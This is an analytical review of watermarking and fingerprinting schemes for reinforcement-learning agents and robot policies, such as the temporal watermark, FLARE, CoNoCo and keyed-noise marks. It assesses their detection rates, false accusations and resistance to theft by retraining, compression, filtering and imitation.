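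Because of the same problem, a thief could easily hide a stolen stochastic agent by making it always take its most probable action. If the recorded APD is 0.3 and 0.7, the suspect's becomes 0 and 1, and the divergence is infinite. Even with the small minimum, it is about 2.15, well over the threshold. The thief wouldn't have to retrain the agent, and a Cart-Pole agent would probably score as well as before. The paper doesn't test this attack. An owner could compare only the most probable actions instead, but with two actions and six states, an agent that chose at random would have a one in 64 chance of matching.

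### The experiments

Chen and colleagues made 20 marked models for each task and compared them with 120 clean models in Cart-Pole and 80 in LunarLander. They tested both marking an agent from the start and adding a mark to a finished agent, because some owners will want the first and others the second.

| | Cart-Pole, marked from the start | Cart-Pole, mark added later | LunarLander, marked from the start | LunarLander, mark added later |
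|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked models detected | 96.7% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean models wrongly identified (error rate) | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Detected after further training by a thief | 95% | 83% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Detected after compression to 16 bits | 91.5% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Average task score | 197.6 | 196.2 | 201.6 | 200.8 |
| Score needed to solve the task | 195 | 195 | 200 | 200 |

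The Cart-Pole scores show that the mark did little harm, since no agent can score more than 200. The LunarLander scores are less informative, because agents can score well above 200 and the paper doesn't give the clean agents' final averages. But its training curves show marked agents learning only slightly more slowly than clean ones.

The mark also survived mild attempts to change the model. The simulated thief trained the stolen agent for another 50 episodes in Cart-Pole, or 100 in LunarLander, which was about 10% of the original training. This is to be expected, because all actions in a damage-free state lead to similar rewards, so ordinary training does little to undo the marked behavior. Chen and colleagues chose only 50 episodes for Cart-Pole because longer training could make the agent worse. A thief might avoid that with a lower learning rate, but the researchers didn't try this.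 They also didn't test distillation, in which a new model learns from the old one's outputs, because they considered it to require too many resources for a thief.

The compression results are harder to explain. Rounding a parameter from 32 to 16 bits normally changes it by less than 0.05%, which should barely affect an APD. Yet detection in Cart-Pole fell from 96.7% to 91.5%. With 20 models, one extra miss changes the rate by five percentage points, so the drop may be chance. The percentages are also a little puzzling, since 96.7% of 20 models is 19.3. They may be averages over repeated tests, but the paper doesn't mention any.

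Such small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 19 of 20 marked models are detected, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 76% to 99%. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 84%. Five errors among 120 clean models is an error rate of 4.2%, with an interval of about 2% to 9%.

### Is a match good evidence of theft?

A match is strong evidence if the owner already has a reason to suspect someone, but weak evidence if the owner tests every agent on the market. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are stolen. At the Cart-Pole rates, where 96.7% of stolen agents and 4.2% of other agents match, the owner would correctly accuse about 10 and wrongly accuse about 42, so only about one accusation in five would be right. If half of the suspected agents were stolen, about 96% of the accusations would be right. Axelsson (1999) made the same point about intrusion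 detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that false alarms limit how useful a detector can be when real intrusions are rare.

The error rate may also be higher for the suspects that matter most, those trained with the same algorithm as the marked models. Of the 120 clean Cart-Pole models, 40 were trained with PPO and 40 with A2C, and these may act quite differently from a REINFORCE agent. The other 40 used REINFORCE, but 20 of them were the owner's own models before marking, and only 20 were new. The paper doesn't break the errors down by group. If all five errors were among the 40 REINFORCE models, the error rate for that group would be 12.5%. The LunarLander test is better in this respect, because all 80 clean models used DQN, like the marked ones.

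The owner also has too much freedom in choosing the threshold. Chen and colleagues advise owners to tune it for each task until they find a "sweet spot", and suggest making it smaller when the bonus is larger. They don't explain why, and a larger bonus should make the mark more distinctive, which would allow a looser threshold. They also don't say whether they chose the threshold of 0.5 using different models from the ones they tested. If they used the same models, the reported rates are probably too good. Tekgul and Asokan handle this better for their fingerprint by publishing curves of how detections and false accusations change with the threshold.

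Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for a more recent robot watermark by the rate of false accusations they allow. In *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, they hide a secret key in the random noise from which a policy generates its actions. They also score each suspect against decoy keys, which puts scores from different tasks on a common scale. With 16 recorded runs per suspect and a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected the mark every time in all four combinations of model and robot they tested. But in the example above, a 1% rate would still produce about 10 false accusations, as many as the correct ones.

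Owners could reduce false accusations by requiring several sequences to match. If errors on two sequences were independent, a 4.2% false-accusation rate would fall to about 0.2%, while the detection rate would fall only from 96.7% to 93.5%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a clean agent that resembles the marked one on one sequence may well resemble it on another. Chen and colleagues suggest using more sequences but don't measure the effect.

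These calculations all assume an honest owner. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a dishonest accuser can choose test inputs on which independent models also give the incriminating answers. The attacks worked against every scheme the researchers tested for image classifiers, and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. They argue that a judge should set the threshold before receiving any claim, and that owners should deposit a timestamped record of the model and its test inputs. The timestamp stops a thief from adding a second mark to a stolen agent and claiming to have owned it first, but it doesn't stop an accuser from choosing inputs that incriminate independent models.

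Nobody seems to have tried this attack on the temporal watermark, but it looks possible. When the pole in Cart-Pole leans far to the right, nearly every good agent pushes the cart right, so a dishonest owner could record a few such states and claim they are a watermark. A judge could reject many of these claims by checking whether the states are damage-free and running the test on independent agents trained for the purpose.

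### Putting the suspect in the right state

To run Verify, the owner has to put the suspect agent in the same exact states many times. This is easy in a simulator, where the owner can reset the cart and pole to any position and velocity. On a real robot, the owner may not be able to restore the same state even twice, let alone 10,000 times. An owner who only has video of the robot can't run the test.

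The repetition also makes the test easier to notice. The marked states look ordinary, but a thief who receives the same one 10,000 times could guess that it is a test and change the answers. The owner could probably use far fewer queries. With 100 samples per state, sampling error would add only about 0.03 to the total divergence over six two-action states, which is small compared with the threshold of 0.5.

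## Does a mark survive when the agent is copied by imitation?

Chen and colleagues designed the temporal watermark to detect theft by copying the parameter file. A thief who imitates the agent instead trains a new network, which has the mark only if it happens to learn it from recordings of the agent's behavior. The group's attack paper shows that imitation removes the older watermark of Behzadan and Hsu from Cart-Pole agents. Neither 2021 paper tests whether the group's own watermark survives imitation.

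### The copies that lost their mark

Chen and colleagues trained marked Cart-Pole agents with A2C, PPO and DQN, three with each. The mark was the secret game from 2019, with five impossible states instead of four. If the paper's numbering starts from zero, the first state is an entrance and the other four form a loop.

They then copied the agents and ran the originals and copies in both games. The copies scored the same as the originals in normal Cart-Pole, but behaved and scored quite differently in the secret game, in all three families. The authors conclude that the attack doesn't reproduce the mark.

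The marked DQN agents did better in the secret game than the marked A2C and PPO agents, which sometimes pick a wrong action by chance. One wrong action ends the game, so an agent that picks the right action 99% of the time would get through only about 86 steps of a 200-step episode on average.

The evidence that the copies lose the mark is convincing but unsurprising. The copy learns from recordings of normal play, which never reaches the secret states, so the recordings contain nothing about how the target acts there. However, the experiment doesn't test unmarked agents in the secret game for comparison, so it can't rule out that the copies kept a faint trace of the mark.

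The attack paper claims more than it tests. It cites the temporal watermark and the 2019 one as examples of the usual approach and says the attack can remove "this watermark mechanism", but its experiment uses only the 2019 design. Unlike that design, the temporal watermark uses states that occur in normal play, and this difference matters most here.

The watermark paper leaves the same gap, because Chen and colleagues dismissed distillation as requiring too many resources for a thief. Copying by imitation is a kind of distillation, and it requires very few resources for Cart-Pole. Their argument may hold for a self-driving car, but it doesn't hold for the tasks in the paper.

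The group tested the mark against further training, but also had reason to think this was a weak challenge. In *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that a stronger removal attack could get past state-of-the-art watermarks on image classifiers with very high success rates, and they proposed ways to strengthen the marks. The temporal watermark paper cites this work, under an earlier title, as a reason to stop relying on special inputs, but doesn't test the new mark against a comparable attack.

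### Would the temporal watermark pass to a copy?

Without an experiment, the answer has to be inferred from how the two methods work, and there are reasons to expect either result.

The mark could survive because it is part of the agent's ordinary behaviour, so a perfect imitator would reproduce it without having to detect it. In Cart-Pole, the owner changes the action in only three of the six marked states (every second one). If a deterministic copy picks the target's action in 97% of states, and the marked states are no harder to copy than the rest, it would match a whole six-state sequence about 83% of the time.

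A stochastic copy might not have to learn the mark fully to be caught. Suppose the marked agent takes the odd action with probability 0.7 in each of the three altered states, where an unmarked agent would take it with probability 0.3. A copy that takes it with probability 0.5 has a divergence of 0.082 in each of these states, or about 0.25 in total. If the copy matches the target in the other three states, it falls within the owner's threshold of 0.5, and Verify identifies it as stolen. A copy that learned nothing of the mark would have a total divergence of about 1.02 and go undetected.

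The marked states are few, and the agent rarely visits them. Suppose the thief records 100 episodes of 200 steps, and the agent passes through a marked sequence in one of them. The recordings contain three odd actions among 20,000. A network trained on them can fit the other actions almost as well without learning these three.

The exact marked states may never recur, because a Cart-Pole state is four real numbers and each episode starts from a random position. The thief could still record unusual behaviour near those states if the marking spread to neighbouring ones. Chen and colleagues don't measure how far it spreads. If it spreads widely, an imitator is more likely to learn it, but the owner has also changed the agent's behaviour in states that WMGen never checked for damage.

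The attacker's quality check wouldn't help the mark survive either, because it measures only the copy's reward. The action in a damage-free state hardly affects that reward, so a copy without the mark passes as easily as one with it.

A high-fidelity copy may still lose the mark, because the attack paper's fidelity standard is looser than the watermark test. If the target pushes left half the time in a given state and the copy does so 70% of the time, the copy passes the fidelity test, but the KL divergence that Verify uses is 0.087. Over six such states the divergence adds up to 0.52, just enough for the copy to pass as unmarked.

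The mark would probably be lost in Cart-Pole, mainly because the thief would record so little of it. Testing this would take little compute. The 20 marked agents could be copied by imitation and Verify run on the copies, then on copies of unmarked agents. The second group is necessary because about 4% of unmarked agents match anyway.

### A fingerprint instead of a watermark

FLARE, Tekgul and Asokan's method, fingerprints an agent with a set of universal adversarial masks. Each mask is a fixed pattern of small changes that makes the agent choose a wrong action when added to almost any game image. The owner wants masks that mislead modified copies of the agent in the same way, but not independently trained agents.

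To find such a mask $m$, the owner trains five more agents with the same algorithm and network design, and searches for the pattern that maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_V(s+m), a_V) - \mathbb{1}[a_V=a_i]\;\mathcal{L}(\pi_i(s+m), a_i)$$

averaged over the extra agents and a sample of states. Here $\pi_V$ is the owner's agent, $\pi_i$ is one of the extra agents, and $a_V$ and $a_i$ are their actions in the clean state $s$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the mask drives an agent away from its usual action. The first term rewards masks that mislead the owner's agent. The second penalises those that mislead the others, but only in states where both agents would normally act alike. No pixel may change by more than 0.05.

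To test a suspected copy, a judge adds a mask to its input images for 40 consecutive steps and gives the same altered images to the original agent. If the two agents choose the same action at least half the time, that mask counts as a vote for theft. The judge repeats this with up to ten masks and decides by majority vote.

Tekgul and Asokan tested six original agents, trained with A2C, DQN and PPO in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. Exact copies agreed with their originals almost 100% of the time. Average agreement with independent agents was below the 0.5 threshold in every case, and the majority vote never classified one as a copy. However, the independent agents that shared the original's algorithm had been used to find the masks, so it isn't surprising that the masks failed to transfer to them. The only independent agents not used to find the masks had been trained with other algorithms. To estimate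 the error rate for the suspects most similar to the original, an owner would need to test new agents trained with the original's algorithm.

FLARE remained effective after further training in Pong, where at least nine of the ten masks still indicated theft after 200 extra episodes. Its main weakness is adversarial training, which teaches an agent to resist small changes to its input. The table shows the results for DQN agents, with the score lost given as a share of the gap between the stolen agent's normal score and the score from the worst possible play.

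| What the thief did to the stolen agent | Pong: votes for theft | Pong: score lost | Ms. Pac-Man: votes for theft | Ms. Pac-Man: score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 episodes of ordinary training | 9 of 10 | 0 | 2 of 10 | 87% |
| Adversarial training, best version | 0 of 10 | 0 | 6 of 10 | none (score improved) |
| Adversarial training, final version | 0 of 10 | 0 | 4 of 10 | 39% |
| The same, but the owner had done it first, best version | 8 of 10 | 0 | 7 of 10 | 15% |
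| The same, but the owner had done it first, final version | 9 of 10 | 0 | 1 of 10 | 55% |

A thief could therefore erase the fingerprint from a Pong agent without lowering its score, unless the owner had trained the agent adversarially before taking the fingerprint. In Ms. Pac-Man, the final version of the agent escaped detection with a 39% loss in score. Tekgul and Asokan say the thief can't evade detection in that game, but this result meets their own criterion for a successful evasion, which is a loss of less than 40%. Ordinary training also caused large losses in Ms. Pac-Man, so a thief who trained the agent more carefully might have escaped without ruining it.

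FLARE doesn't settle whether a fingerprint survives imitation. Tekgul and Asokan exclude imitation from their threat model, after failing to make good copies with the 2021 attack. They suggest that fingerprints might survive, because Chen and colleagues found that adversarial examples carry over from a copy to its target. This evidence is weak. The experiment didn't separate the effect of copying from the effect of sharing an algorithm family, and a FLARE mask must not work on the whole family. Masked images, like the secret states of 2019, also never occur in normal play, so an imitator wouldn't see how the target responds to them. However, Tekgul and Asokan note that fingerprints for ordinary classifiers have resisted extraction better than watermarks.

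### Hiding the mark in a robot's noise

Two later methods for robots put the mark in the random numbers that a policy uses to choose its actions. Amir, Flageat and Prorok of Cambridge University present the first, CoNoCo (Colored Noise Coherency), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*. They designed it to let an auditor recognise a policy from a video of the robot.

Many robot policies compute an average action and add noise to it:

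$$a_k = \mu(o_k) + \Sigma(o_k)\,\epsilon_k$$

Here $o_k$ is what the robot observes at step $k$, $\mu$ is the average action, $\Sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\epsilon_k$ is a random draw. Normally the draws are independent. CoNoCo generates them from a secret seed and filters them so that their energy falls within a secret frequency band. The action probabilities at each step stay the same, but the noise at one step is related to the noise at the next.

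The auditor regenerates the secret noise and compares it with the robot's recorded movement using coherency, a kind of correlation for a single frequency. If the robot's body turns commands into movement in a fixed, linear way, it doesn't reduce the coherency, so the auditor can look for a mark in the motor torques by measuring speeds on video. Other movement at that frequency reduces it. If $q$ is the power of the mark divided by the power of everything else at that frequency, the squared coherency is $q/(q+1)$, so the coherency is about 0.71 when the two powers are equal.

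Detection was close to perfect in three simulated tasks, including from rendered video, with about 1,000 policy steps per recording. It also worked on a real wheeled robot tracked with motion capture.

Chen and colleagues present the temporal watermark as a black-box method, but Amir and colleagues describe it as "white-box". Both descriptions are correct under their own definitions. Verification doesn't require the suspect agent's parameters, but the owner has to place the agent in chosen states and see its exact actions. Amir and colleagues count any need for internal states, action logs or special test environments as white-box access.

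The CoNoCo paper doesn't test its method against any version of the 2021 watermark. Its three baselines are a sum of secret sine waves, a pseudo-random sequence, and an adaptation of SynthID, a watermark for text from language models. The sine waves were about as easy to detect as CoNoCo, but an auditor could also detect them with the wrong key.

### Can a thief filter the noise out?

The second method, the keyed-noise watermark of Liu and colleagues, is partly a response to CoNoCo. They argue that a mark in a narrow frequency band is easy to find and remove. To show this, they added a mark between 1 and 2 Hz to the actions of two robot models, then filtered out frequencies from 0.8 to 2.2 Hz. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection from a single run fell from 82% to 17% on one model and from 95% to 18% on the other. But they used their own sine wave rather than CoNoCo's filtered noise, so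 the test shows a weakness of the general approach, not of CoNoCo itself.

Amir and colleagues anticipated the attack and reply that the filter also removes part of the robot's intended movement. In their numerical example, it distorted the movement by 37.5%, but that example used an artificial policy with 60% of its signal inside the secret band. Elsewhere they advise owners to choose a band that the policy hardly uses, since this makes the mark easier to detect, but it also means that filtering out the mark distorts the movement less.

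Liu and colleagues avoid the narrow band by marking the noise before it enters the model. They work with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, and with related models that first predict how the scene will change. Both start from a vector of random noise $z$ and transform it into a short series of actions. In up to five such series per run, the owner replaces $z$ with

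$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z + \beta r$$

where $r$ is noise generated from the secret key. Since $z$ and $r$ are independent and each has variance 1, $z'$ also has variance $(1-\beta^2)+\beta^2=1$, and looks like ordinary noise to anyone without the key. In the experiments $\beta$ was 1, so the keyed noise replaced the ordinary noise completely.

To check a suspect, the owner searches for the noise that would make the original model produce the recorded actions, then compares it with $r$. This check is reliable with 16 undisturbed runs, but interference can make it fail. In one of the four combinations of model and robot tasks, strong smoothing or added jitter cut the detection rate to below 20%, even with 64 runs, while the robot still succeeded about 95% of the time.

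Neither mark is stored in the model's parameters, so a thief who took only the parameter file and supplied ordinary noise would get a policy without either mark. The temporal watermark would survive this theft. The newer methods suit cases where someone resells or misuses a packaged policy together with its noise generator.

### What an imitator can learn

Imitation should remove both noise marks because the new policy draws its own noise. Amir and colleagues concede that distillation might remove CoNoCo's mark but don't test this. Liu and colleagues test distillation on their own mark, and their experiment is the most informative one here about which marks a copy can inherit.

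For one of the two models, they kept the observations from a set of robot demonstrations and replaced the actions with the marked model's. They trained a student on these pairs, then ran it with ordinary noise. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a run of the marked student scores higher than a run of a student trained without the mark. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.504 for this model and 0.508 for the other, so the mark had disappeared.

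They then tried a mark that was easier to learn. They used the robot's current state to select one change to the noise from a table of 20, 80 or 160 fixed changes. The same state now always pushed the actions in the same direction, which gave the student a pattern to copy. The AUC rose to between 0.74 and 0.87.

An AUC of 0.74 may be enough for a usable test if the owner can record many runs. By Liu and colleagues' formula for combining runs, it would correspond to about 90% detection from 16 runs at a 1% false-positive rate. This assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, and that clean students don't differ much from one another. The drawbacks are that the noise no longer looks exactly ordinary and that there are far fewer possible keys.

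Like this second mark, the temporal watermark ties particular actions to particular states, so an imitator could in principle learn it. But the table affects the robot's actions throughout a run, while the Cart-Pole watermark alters only three actions in a sequence of six states. To make the mark survive imitation, an owner would have to alter the agent's actions in many more of the states it commonly visits. WMGen would then have to find that many damage-free states, and a thief would have more chances to notice something odd.
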